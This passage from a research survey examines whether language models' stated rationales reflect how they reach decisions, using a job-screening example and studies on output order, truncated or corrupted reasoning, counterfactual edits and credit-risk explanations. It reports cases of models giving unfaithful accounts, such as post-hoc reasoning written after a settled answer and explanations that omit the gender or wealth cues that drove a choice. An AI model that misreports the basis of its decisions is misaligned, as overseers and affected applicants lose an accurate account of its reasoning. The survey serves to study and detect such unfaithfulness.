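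Vague explanations can also pass a check against the record. He and Martens count a value as correct if the explanation does not state one, so "many absences" passes where "12 absences" might fail. In the screening case, software could check a certificate or an employment date against the application, but "vague project descriptions" is a judgment, and the record has no entry to compare it with.

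Passing every check does not show that a rationale is faithful, because the checks compare it with the verdict and the record, not with the process that produced the verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a separate model whether judges' critiques supported their verdicts. In seven of eight settings, agreement was higher when the critique came after the verdict, and so could not have influenced it, than when the critique came first.

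Reasoning written before an answer can have the same weakness. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used an internal signal to estimate when a model had settled on its answer. The most common mismatch between the text and the signal was a series of plausible steps written after that point, which a reader looking for contradictions would not notice. Replacing the text of those steps left the accuracy of the final answers essentially unchanged.

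An explanation can report the computed factors correctly and still leave out what matters to the applicant. In the credit system, a past default ranked 16th of 17 factors because the loan grade already reflected it. An applicant refused because of a poor grade could receive an explanation that passes all three checks but never mentions the default that lowered the grade.

A rationale that fails a check against the record may still be faithful. If a screening model missed a certificate on the second page of an application and rejected the applicant for lacking one, its rationale would be wrong about the record but would give the actual reason for the rejection.

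## Explaining before or after deciding

Checking a rationale against the verdict and the record cannot show whether it influenced the decision, but the order of the output narrows the possibilities. A rationale written before the verdict may influence it, but the model may instead rely on the application, which is still in its prompt. A rationale written after the verdict cannot influence it, but may still describe its cause correctly, for example by naming the missing certificate that led to a rejection.

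Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, distinguish causal from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if the decision depends on it, and explanatorily faithful if it reflects how the model decided. Only an explanation written before the decision can be causally faithful, but one written before or after can be explanatorily faithful.

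A model can give a correct rationale after deciding without having any insight into its own decision. Siegel and colleagues point out that when a problem has one natural solution, a model trained to write explanations that people find plausible may describe its decision correctly by coincidence. Almost any recruiter would expect a technician to need the certificate, so a model could name it correctly just by guessing what a recruiter would say.

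### Accuracy in the two orders

Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models, to classify documents and quote the passages that supported each label. They used 300 cases from each of five datasets and had the models quote the passages either before or after giving the label. The table gives the share of correct labels.

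| Task | GPT-4, label first | GPT-4, evidence first | Gemini, label first | Gemini, evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 89.7% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| Scientific claims | 87.0% | 83.3% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| Personal attacks in comments | 79.0% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 69.0% |
| Comparisons of medical treatments | 87.0% | 88.8% | 83.9% | 83.1% |
| Health claims | 83.5% | 78.3% | 80.9% | 81.9% |

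Elbakian and Carton report that GPT-4 did significantly better on reading comprehension, scientific claims and health claims when it decided first, and that Gemini showed no significant differences. In their introduction, they nevertheless write that the order does not matter. They ran the models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 and report no reruns, so sampling may account for part of the gaps. The percentages also appear to leave out answers without a valid quotation. On the medical comparisons, GPT-4 produced a valid quotation in only 179 of 300 cases when the evidence came first, and its reported 88.8% corresponds to 159 of those 179. The results for the two orders may therefore cover different sets of cases.

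Average accuracy can also hide large changes in individual verdicts. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on questions about images, changing only whether the model gave its answer or a short explanation first. In one task, the model chose which of two images matched a caption. When the first image was correct, Qwen2.5-VL chose it 71.5% of the time if it explained first and 42.5% if it answered first. When the second image was correct, the figures were 55.5% and 82.5%. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in both orders (63.5% and 62.5%), but the model leaned toward the first image when it explained first and toward the second when it answered first.

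Some of these differences may come from formatting. Explaining first produced more answers that the software could not read, such as a new caption instead of the name of one of the options. Training on the same explanations in both orders largely removed these errors and made the verdicts from the two orders agree more often. For images that contradicted a written statement, agreement rose from 58.1% of cases before training to 93.5% after.

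Liang and colleagues treat agreement between the verdicts a model gives before and after explaining as a sign that its explanations are faithful. This inference is weak, because the verdicts would also agree if the explanations had no effect on them. The other model, LLaVA, almost always chose the first image. When the second image was correct, its two verdicts agreed 98.7% of the time and its accuracy was 0.8%.

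### How order changes choices and reasons

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked models to answer survey questions about affordable housing as residents with given backgrounds. It compared the choices each model made when it also had to give a rationale with the choices it made when it didn't, a useful baseline that the other comparisons lack.

| Model | Same choice when the rationale came after | Same choice when the rationale came before |
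|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

The middle column is the baseline, because any change there must come from sampling or from the request for a rationale. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that such a request may alter the decision. Phi-4 changed 20.6% of its choices even when the rationale came after the decision, so most of the apparent effect of explaining first was already present in the baseline. Gemma changed 1.4% of its choices in the baseline and 35.3% when the rationale came first, which is strong evidence that writing the rationale first affected its choices.

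The output order also changed the reasons. When the rationale came first, distance from the housing project appeared in the rationales 14 to 34 percentage points more often, depending on the model, and affordability appeared 15 points less often in Qwen's. Two employers using the same model with different output orders could therefore tend to give applicants different reasons, even when the decisions matched.

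Quoted evidence may be less sensitive to order. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) compared the passages that models cited when their explanation came first and when it came last, and reports an average Jaccard similarity of 0.87. Desai and colleagues found that lists of evidence were similarly stable across reruns.

### Judges without a rationale

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges that give no rationale. Thirteen models compared pairs of chatbot answers, with each pair shown in both orders. In the first experiment, the judges explained each verdict before giving it. In the second, they gave only the verdict. A pair counted as inconsistent if the judge's preference changed when the answers were swapped.

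In the easier set, where models of very different ability wrote the answers, removing the rationale increased inconsistency for 10 of the 13 judges. In the harder set, where a single model wrote all the answers to each question, removing it increased inconsistency for seven judges and reduced it for six. For example, inconsistency rose from 41.3% to 64.9% for Qwen3-30B but fell from 46.7% to 34.9% for DeepSeek-V3.

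Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the rationale more than strong ones do. Their figures support this only in part. GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge on the harder set, was less inconsistent without a rationale (down from 50.2% to 41.7%), and the much smaller Qwen3-4B hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3, their example of a strong model, was the third least consistent of the 13 judges when it explained its verdicts.

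The results also differ from Yorke's, in which GPT-4.1 changed far more verdicts on a rerun when it reasoned first. But the studies used different measures. Yorke repeated identical prompts, while Feng and colleagues' measure of inconsistency combines order effects with ordinary variation between runs. The studies don't establish a general rule about whether writing a rationale makes a model's verdicts more consistent, so users need to test the particular model and task.

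### Explaining first and faithfulness

Siegel and colleagues made the broadest comparison of how faithful explanations are when models give them before or after answering. They tested 75 models on three datasets of language and common-sense questions, inserting a random adjective or adverb into a question and checking whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentioned the word. Their measures rate a model as more faithful if its explanations mention the inserted words more often when those words changed the answer. Explaining first typically improved neither accuracy nor faithfulness.

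This result may not apply to harder tasks. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the models could answer these questions without reasoning in advance, in which case explaining first would add little. They note that Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that written reasoning helped substantially with mathematics but much less with other kinds of questions.

Explaining first also tended to make the models more confident in their verdicts, as measured by token probabilities. That confidence can mislead. Suppose a screening model writes a rationale for rejection in 70% of runs and a rationale for advancing the applicant in 30%, and the verdict then follows the rationale with a probability of 0.99. Each run will look almost certain, but the overall chance of rejection is:

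0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

Comparing the two orders shows whether writing a rationale first changes the verdict, but not which parts of the text matter. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, popularized tests that alter the reasoning itself. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) offers a convenient notation, in which the reasoning is a series of sentences R₁, R₂, ..., Rₙ that leads to an answer A. A truncation test then works as follows:

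1. The model writes its full reasoning and gives the answer A.
2. The researcher keeps only the first k sentences and makes the model answer immediately. Call this answer Aₖ.
3. The researcher repeats this for different values of k and many cases, and calculates how often the early answer matches the final one:

Match(k) = share of cases in which Aₖ = A

Suppose a researcher deletes all of a screening model's reasoning (k = 0), and the model still gives the same verdict for 90 of 100 applications. Setting aside random variation, the reasoning changed the outcome for the other ten. The model could reach the same verdict on the 90 without the reasoning, but it may still have used the reasoning when it was available, just as a person may work through a sum whose answer they could have guessed.

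In a corruption test, the researcher inserts an error into the model's written reasoning, such as changing "The applicant has no certificate" to "The applicant has the certificate", and the model continues from there. If the verdict changes to "advance", the sentence can influence the decision. If the model still rejects the applicant, it may be ignoring the written reasoning, or it may have checked the application and corrected the error. Short tenure alone may also be enough for a rejection. A low rate of changed verdicts therefore does not prove that the reasoning had no effect on the decision.

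A high rate can be misleading too. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a stronger form of corruption, in which a model rewrites the whole explanation to support a different option while keeping the original style. A second prompt supplies the new explanation and asks for the option that best answers the question "based on the explanation". A model that follows this instruction will often switch, whether or not its original answer depended on an explanation. A switch shows that the explanation can change the answer when the prompt tells the model to use it, so a fairer test would leave out that instruction.

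### What the tests find in reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to write long working notes before they answer, so they suit these tests. The résumé experiment by Macar and colleagues suggests that the notes can shift a decision until the model has settled on it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* likewise found that the text of later steps made almost no difference to accuracy.

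These findings make it misleading to call a whole reasoning text faithful or unfaithful. An early sentence may change the decision, while an equally fluent later one may only elaborate on it. The results of a test that corrupts one random sentence will depend on where that sentence falls, so researchers should report its position as well as the rate of changed answers.

The evidence comes largely from open models, because researchers have to edit the reasoning and make the model continue from it. Commercial providers often hide the full reasoning or show only a summary, which cannot be used for a truncation test. Employers who use such a service usually cannot tell when the model settled on a rejection.

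### A separate rationale after hidden reasoning

Reasoning models have made a third arrangement common. The model works through the case in notes that the user may never see, returns a verdict, and then writes a short rationale. If r stands for the notes, the probability of the whole output is:

p(r, v, e | x) = p(r | x) · p(v | x, r) · p(e | x, r, v)

The notes can influence both the verdict and the rationale. The rationale could accurately summarize the notes or leave out the consideration that mattered most. In the screening case, the notes might discuss the career gap at length before the model rejects the applicant and cites only the missing certificate.

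Such a rationale may misreport the notes, or it may report them accurately even though they did not determine the verdict. Comparing the rationale with the notes can reveal the first failure, but detecting the second requires an experiment on the notes. If the user asks for the rationale in a later message, some systems will already have removed the notes from the model's input. The last factor then becomes p(e | x, v), and the model has to reconstruct its reasons from the application and the verdict.

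*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about the short rationales. It found that explanations written for users and reasoning notes both helped other models predict the behavior of the model that wrote them. The two texts could still give different reasons in a particular case, since different texts can each contain useful information.

Developers often ask for a verdict and a reason as separate fields, and may put the reason first so that the model thinks before it decides. A reasoning model may already have decided in its hidden notes, in which case the order makes little difference. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, fit this explanation. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, removing its visible rationale changed its inconsistency only from 7.2% to 8.2% on the easier set and from 25.0% to 24.4% on the harder one.

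### Which order to use

Explaining first makes most sense when the task requires several steps, such as adding up an applicant's experience from overlapping jobs and comparing the total with a minimum. The model can then use the intermediate results in its verdict. Researchers can also truncate or corrupt the explanation to test its influence on the verdict. When the main danger is that a label will sway the judgment, a stricter version of this order is to write evidence notes and lock them before scoring, as Tapwal and colleagues did.

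Deciding first is better for learning what the model would decide without explaining itself, although many of Phi-4's choices changed even when it was asked to give its rationale afterward. This order also usually produces output that is easier for software to read, and it lets a researcher hold one verdict fixed and sample 50 explanations of it. With a reasoning model, anyone auditing decisions should also keep the working notes if the provider makes them available, since neither order of the visible fields can replace them.

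Neither order guarantees consistent rationales. If the verdict comes first, the model can output "reject" and then give any of the four reasons. The inconsistency is then confined to the reasons, so an employer who checks only that the verdicts match will miss it. The model can give any of the same reasons when the rationale comes first, but a different reason may then lead to a different verdict, which a few reruns may reveal.

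## Changing the facts that a rationale cites

If a model's stated reason for rejecting an applicant is a missing certificate, a researcher can add the certificate to the application and ask again. This counterfactual edit tests the reason directly, which rerunning the same prompt or changing irrelevant details cannot do.

Changing the cited facts can also help to choose between inconsistent rationales. In the screening case, 22 of the 50 rationales cite the missing certificate and 15 cite short tenure. Suppose adding the certificate changes 45 of the 50 rejections to advances, while lengthening the applicant's earlier jobs changes only two. If the model gives its verdict first, all 50 rationales are accounts of the same computation. The 22 rationales that cite the certificate would then have named a fact the verdict depended on, unlike the 15 that cite tenure.

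However, a changed verdict doesn't prove that the model based its original decision on the stated reason. The model might also advance the applicant if the researcher added ten years at a leading competitor, but that wouldn't show that it had rejected the applicant for lacking that experience. Any added sentence might also change the verdict in a close case, regardless of its content. A good test therefore needs a comparison edit of similar size that is unrelated to the stated reason.

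### Hidden influences and inserted reasons

Two papers from 2023 introduced influential tests of this kind. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues looked for influences on a model's answer that its explanation leaves out. They took ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence about each, such as what the person was doing. They found that models sometimes cited this evidence to justify a choice that rested on a stereotype.

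*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives a hiring example inspired by that work. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, repeating the question 100 times. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

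In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues inserted words into a text until the model's answer changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned them. In one example, a model read about a man in a black suit and had to decide whether the text supported the description "a tall person in a suit". It answered that the text left this open, because not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model correctly switched to "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the color.

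The models in this study, all built on the small T5-base, failed in this way on up to 37% of test cases in language inference and up to 59% in a set of common-sense questions. Atanasova and colleagues tried only a limited number of words and positions, so a longer search might have found more failures. They acknowledged that an inserted word can shift a model's focus to another part of the text, in which case an explanation that omits the word could be accurate. They assumed this was rare but left it to others to check.

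Researchers still use this test. Siegel and colleagues used a version of it to compare the two output orders, and *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of inserting "secretly" into a sentence about a worker who stays late to finish a colleague's report.

Matton and colleagues object that such a test measures the faithfulness of the explanation for the edited text, and the explanation for the original text may be more or less faithful. Atanasova and colleagues also built a new input from the reasons given in the original explanation and checked whether the model still returned the same answer. When the task was to pick which of two sentences defied common sense, the answer changed in 23% to 40% of cases, depending on how they had trained the model. In those cases, the stated reasons were not enough to produce the original answer.

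### Supplying the missing fact

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested rejections that name something missing. The candidates were possible answers to factual questions, such as films and people, rather than job applicants. The experiment had five steps:

1. The model reads a question and short profiles of four or six candidates, and picks one.
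2. It names a candidate that it ruled out and says what that candidate's profile lacks.
3. Software finds a sentence that states this kind of fact about another candidate, and changes its subject to the rejected one.
4. The software adds the sentence to the rejected candidate's profile. In a second version, it adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. In two more versions, it adds the same kinds of sentence to the profile of a candidate that the model never mentioned and that also lacks the fact.
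5. The model answers each version in a fresh prompt, with greedy decoding.

Rastogi also repeated every unedited prompt, and the model made the same choice in all 1,264 cases. Any change after an edit must therefore have come from the edit.

In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to choose which of two films, *The Hole in the Wall* or *Nootrukku Nooru*, had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and said that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a false sentence saying that this director had died in 2010, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season did not make the model switch.

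The stated reason seems to have mattered here, but it was a poor one. *The Hole in the Wall* was not one of the two films in the question, so a careful reader would have rejected it no matter what its profile said about the director.

In the largest run, the same three open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered 387 items with four candidates and 563 with six. The table compares pairs of edits. "25 to 7" means that on 25 items only the first edit moved the choice to the edited candidate, and on 7 items only the second did. The p-values are corrected for Rastogi's 12 comparisons.

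| Comparison | Four candidates | Six candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate | 25 to 7 (p = 0.021) | 32 to 15 (p = 0.149) |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 (p = 0.243) | 22 to 5 (p = 0.017) |
| Rejected against unmentioned candidate, with the missing fact | 34 to 18 (p = 0.243) | 51 to 25 (p = 0.035) |
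| Rejected against unmentioned candidate, with the irrelevant sentence | 19 to 9 (p = 0.349) | 36 to 9 (p = 0.0008) |

The first result is the best evidence that the stated reasons had some effect. Its odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57, and it remained significant when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. The absolute effect is small, since the difference of 18 items is about 5% of the total, and on most items even the missing fact did not change the choice. This is partly expected, because Rastogi excluded every case in which the rejected candidate was the right answer.

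Rastogi had designed the study mainly to detect an effect on the unmentioned candidate. If a model rejects candidates because they lack a date of death, adding one should help any such candidate. With four candidates, this comparison went in the expected direction but was not significant after the correction. With six candidates, it was significant, but only because of one model, Mistral-7B. A separate test on three other models found no significant effect on either candidate, although both comparisons again favored the missing fact.

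### Why the location of the edit mattered

The strongest result came from text unrelated to the stated reason. With six candidates, the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice much more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than to the unmentioned candidate's.

This may be because the candidate a model explicitly rejects is usually its second choice. Before any edit, the rejected candidate had an average probability of 0.140, compared with 0.060 for the unmentioned one, so a smaller increase could make it the model's top choice. Rastogi checked this by looking only at items where the two probabilities started close together. The rejected candidate still came out ahead, by 8 items to 1, but nearly all of these items came from a single model, and a stricter match left too few items for a firm conclusion.

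Whatever the cause, if Rastogi had only added the missing fact to the rejected profile and counted the changes, some changes caused by the disturbance would have looked like evidence for the stated reason.

The irrelevant sentences were also imperfect controls because they differed from the sentences with the missing fact in how natural they looked to the models. In the one-third of four-candidate items where the two kinds of sentence were closest in naturalness, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

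Many of the stated reasons were false to begin with. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific gap, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Asking the models what they had ruled out also produced many rejections that would not have appeared in a free explanation. In a pilot, the models named a missing fact in 72.5% of cases when asked this question, but in only 20.8% when they explained their decisions freely.

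An error in the software nearly changed the conclusions. In 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check, the original rule for reading the model's choice returned the candidate that the model had rejected. For example, when a response began with *Nootrukku Nooru* and then explained the case against *The Hole in the Wall*, the rule recorded *The Hole in the Wall* as the choice. With this rule, six of the 12 comparisons would have been significant instead of four. The rule was most likely to fail when a model discussed the option it had rejected, which an experiment on rationales encourages.

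### Measuring every fact in the question

Rastogi tested one cited fact at a time. Matton and colleagues instead estimated the influence of every fact in a question and compared it with the influence that the model's explanations implied. GPT-4o listed the facts, which the researchers call concepts, then rewrote the question to remove or replace each one. The model under test answered every version 50 times.

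For a question x and a concept C, let x′ be a version of the question in which only C has changed, and let y be a possible answer. The causal effect of C is:

CE(x, C) = average over all x′ of Σ p(y | x′) ln [p(y | x′) / p(y | x)], summed over the answers y

This is 0 if the edits leave the distribution of answers unchanged, and it grows as the answers shift. The explanation-implied effect, EE(x, C), is the share of explanations that present C as an influence, averaged over the original question and its edited versions. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question:

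F(x) = corr[CE(x, C), EE(x, C)]

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man had signed up to help with a bake sale. The low-income man was asking for help with the measurements, and the rich man was double-checking the oven temperature. The model had to say which of them was generally incompetent, or that this was undetermined. GPT-4o's results were:

| Concept | Causal effect | Explanation-implied effect |
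|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had almost no effect, and never their wealth, which had a large effect. The plain correlation for these three rows is −0.50. Matton and colleagues published a score of −0.34 because they used a statistical model that combines information from different questions to reduce noise.

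GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and said that the men's behavior was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often picked the man who was asking for help, although his behavior was just as ambiguous. Ambiguity therefore cannot have been the whole reason for its caution, and its explanations left out the effect of the wealth information. Matton and colleagues suggest that the mention of a social group triggered behavior learned in safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful judgments.

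The method also found misleading explanations in medicine. For a question about a patient who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

The overall scores are less informative than these examples. On 30 questions about social groups, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The older GPT-3.5 scored highest on both, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that this could be due to chance.

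A single question's score can also be nearly meaningless. In the bake-sale question, Claude's three causal effects all rounded to 0.03, so its explanations had hardly any difference in influence to reflect. Claude's score of 0.45 must come mostly from tiny differences and from the other questions.

### Stated and measured influence in credit decisions

Credit applications suit this kind of comparison because a researcher can change their values one at a time. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small open models estimate the chance that borrowers would repay their loans. They measured each factor's influence using SHAP values from 250 loans. In a separate prompt, they asked each model whether a factor would have a positive, negative or neutral effect.

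The detailed comparison covers two factors, the loan's sub-grade and the borrower's debt-to-income ratio. In all three models' explanations, a higher debt ratio counted against the borrower. SHAP values showed the same effect for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but in Gemma-2-9B high ratios raised the estimated chance of repayment. For sub-grade, the direction given in the explanations matched the SHAP values in all three models.

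The abstract's claim that the models' explanations often failed to match the SHAP values is too strong, because only one of six comparisons showed a mismatch. The models gave only the direction of each factor's effect and did not rank the factors, so the study cannot show whether they could identify which factors mattered most. The question about each factor did not refer to a particular application, so the answers may reflect general beliefs about lending instead of reasons for a decision.

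*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, a larger study by the same group, tested four models on three financial tasks. Average agreement on direction ranged from 25% to 57%, depending on the model and the prompt. Because "neutral" was also a possible answer, random guessing would score about 33%. Gemma-2-9B scored clearly above that, while Qwen-2.5-7B scored below it with both prompts. Each task had only 12 to 20 factors, so a few answers could change a score considerably.

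SHAP values are themselves estimates. The method mixes values from different loans and measures how the prediction changes, which can produce impossible applications, such as a loan with grade A and sub-grade G5. A model's predictions for such applications may be a poor guide to how it treats real borrowers.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, avoided artificial cases by fitting a regression to models' decisions on 600 applications from a historical German dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported giving foreign-worker status a high weight in 56.8% of cases. In the regression, the status had a relative weight of 0.15, which fell to 0.03 when the prompt described the lender's past policy. Only the lower figure clearly conflicts with the model's report, since 0.15 is close to the weight that the lender gave to housing or length of employment. If the model did exaggerate, it overstated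 the influence of a sensitive attribute, which is the reverse of the nurse example.

### Removing the stated reason and the measured one

A regression can show which factors correlate with a model's decisions, but confirming that those factors affect the decisions still requires editing them. Freedman and Toni (2026) used both methods in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They had four models, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as safety and efficacy, and the model had to name the attribute that mattered most.

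Using 400 problems for each setting, the researchers fitted the formula:

ln [p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ

Here p is the probability that the model chooses option A, dᵢ is A's advantage over B on attribute i, and βᵢ is the weight of that attribute. The main driver of a choice is the attribute whose βᵢdᵢ most strongly supports that choice. On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices, and its main driver matched the attribute the model named 61.0% of the time.

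Some of the disagreement came from cases where the top two attributes had nearly equal influence, so naming the second instead of the first was a minor error. The model's answer differed from the formula's 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two were closest in influence, and 11% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

Freedman and Toni then took 314 cases of disagreement and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the formula's main driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the attribute that the model had named changed it in 36.0%. The formula was the better guide, but the stated reasons may still have mattered. Some of the changes may have been ordinary variation, since across the whole study, two versions of the same problem that differed only in order or sampling led to the same choice just 73% of the time.

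Models may be able to report more about their decisions than these results suggest. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using particular attribute weights, then asked the models what weights they used. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that fitted the models' decisions. Because the training had set these weights, the models could not have guessed them from common knowledge. Further training on accurate reports made the reports more accurate. A correlation of about 0.5 still leaves most of the variation in the weights unexplained, so it would not justify relying on the stated reason in a single case.

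### Edits that the model writes itself

An applicant may want to know what would have led to a different verdict. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to edit each case after making a prediction, so that they would have predicted the opposite. They then gave the edited case to the same model in a new conversation. They called an edit valid if the prediction changed, and minimal if no smaller edit would have changed it.

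Finding the smallest effective edit is usually impractical, because a text can change in endless ways. Mayne and colleagues solved this by using simple cases and testing every possible combination. In one task, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether their income exceeded $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were only 1,920 cases. The other tasks, about house prices and heart disease, had four factors each. The researchers measured how far an edit overshot as:

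Excess distance = distance from the original to the edit − distance from the original to the nearest case with the opposite prediction

The distance is the average change across the factors, with each change measured as a fraction of that factor's full range. A distance of 1 means every factor moved from one extreme to the other.

When the seven models were not told how large their edits should be, 97% of their edits in the income task were valid, but across all tasks only 3% were exactly minimal. OpenAI's o3 always changed its prediction, but it overshot by an average of 0.42 on house prices. In 46% of the cases where it was asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house the task allowed.

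When the instructions asked for the smallest possible edit, validity in the income task fell to 36%, and the share of exactly minimal edits across all tasks rose only to 15%. The models now tended to change too little. In a hiring decision, an edit that is too large would show applicants that they would have succeeded with every qualification on the list, which is true but useless. If the edit is too small, applicants might wrongly conclude that one more month of experience would have been enough.

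Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the invalid edits. Llama 3.3 70B's predictions were stable enough that 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the task. The arithmetic was not always too hard either, since o3 identified the nearest of four cases in all 1,000 trials. A more likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. The researchers found no explicit attempt to do so in 30 reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1 70B, which often wrote as if someone else's system had made the prediction. Telling DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

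*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models, from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models edited film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse their own classifications. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success.

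The difference in tasks may account for this. A model can reverse its verdict on a film review by replacing "terrible" with "wonderful", which it can do by knowing about film reviews, with little knowledge of itself. It is much harder to find the exact age at which its own income prediction changes from general knowledge alone. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how similar each edited text was to the original, but they did not know the smallest edit that would have worked. Their results therefore do not show that larger models avoid the trade-off between valid and minimal edits.

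In one version of the experiment, the models first had to identify the main reasons for their classification and then edit the corresponding words. These edits were smaller and more plausible, in that they focused more on the passages that people had marked as important, but they were less faithful because they generally changed the classification less often.

### When correcting a true reason changes nothing

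All of these tests can wrongly count against an accurate rationale if the decision is overdetermined. If the missing certificate and short tenure are each enough for a rejection, adding only the certificate doesn't change the decision, and a rationale that cited the missing certificate looks wrong. The causal effect defined by Matton and colleagues has the same problem, because they change one concept at a time.

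Changing the two facts both separately and together can resolve this. The table shows the verdicts that four possible decision rules would produce.

| Certificate | Tenure | Either weakness is enough to reject | Only the certificate matters | Rejection requires both weaknesses | Neither matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Short | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Added | Short | Reject | Advance | Advance | Reject |
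| Missing | Long | Reject | Reject | Advance | Reject |
| Added | Long | Advance | Advance | Advance | Reject |

If either weakness is enough on its own, editing one at a time gives the same results as if neither mattered. Only the last row distinguishes these two cases. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) proves that correcting just one of several independent reasons cannot reverse a decision, so in the first case a true rationale that cites only one weakness is poor advice for an applicant.

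The number of runs this approach needs rises quickly with the number of weaknesses. The four weaknesses in the screening case can occur in 16 combinations, so running each combination 50 times would take 800 runs for one applicant. Larger edits also change more of the text, which makes it harder to rule out that the rewording, rather than the new facts, caused the new verdict. An application with a new certificate, longer jobs, clearer project descriptions and no career gap is almost a different application, so the model's decision to advance it gives little evidence of why it rejected the original.

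The rationales can at least help a researcher decide which edits to try first. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. They found that the models' own explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, while methods that edit the records many times were more reliable but required a lot of computation. They combined the two approaches by collecting the most important features named in response to three different prompts and starting the search for effective edits there. The resulting explanations were similar in quality to those from the more reliable methods and took as little as a tenth of the computation. In the screening case, a researcher could likewise start by changing the facts cited in all four reasons from the 50 runs, including the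 career gap that only four runs mentioned.

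## Whether rationales help predict the model

An employer who knows why a model rejected one applicant should be better at predicting how it will treat a similar one. Researchers can therefore test whether rationales contain useful information, instead of only looking for faults in them. An observer, who may be a person or another model, sees one case with the model's verdict and predicts its verdict on a related case. The simulatability gain is the improvement when the observer also reads the rationale:

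Gain = accuracy with the rationale − accuracy without it

Suppose an observer predicts a screening model's verdicts on 100 applications that resemble one it rejected, and gets 70 right. After reading that the rejected applicant lacked a certificate, the observer corrects 15 of the 30 wrong predictions but spoils 6 of the right ones. The total is now 79, a gain of 9 percentage points. Since the largest possible gain was 30 points, the normalized gain is 9/30, or 30%:

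Normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

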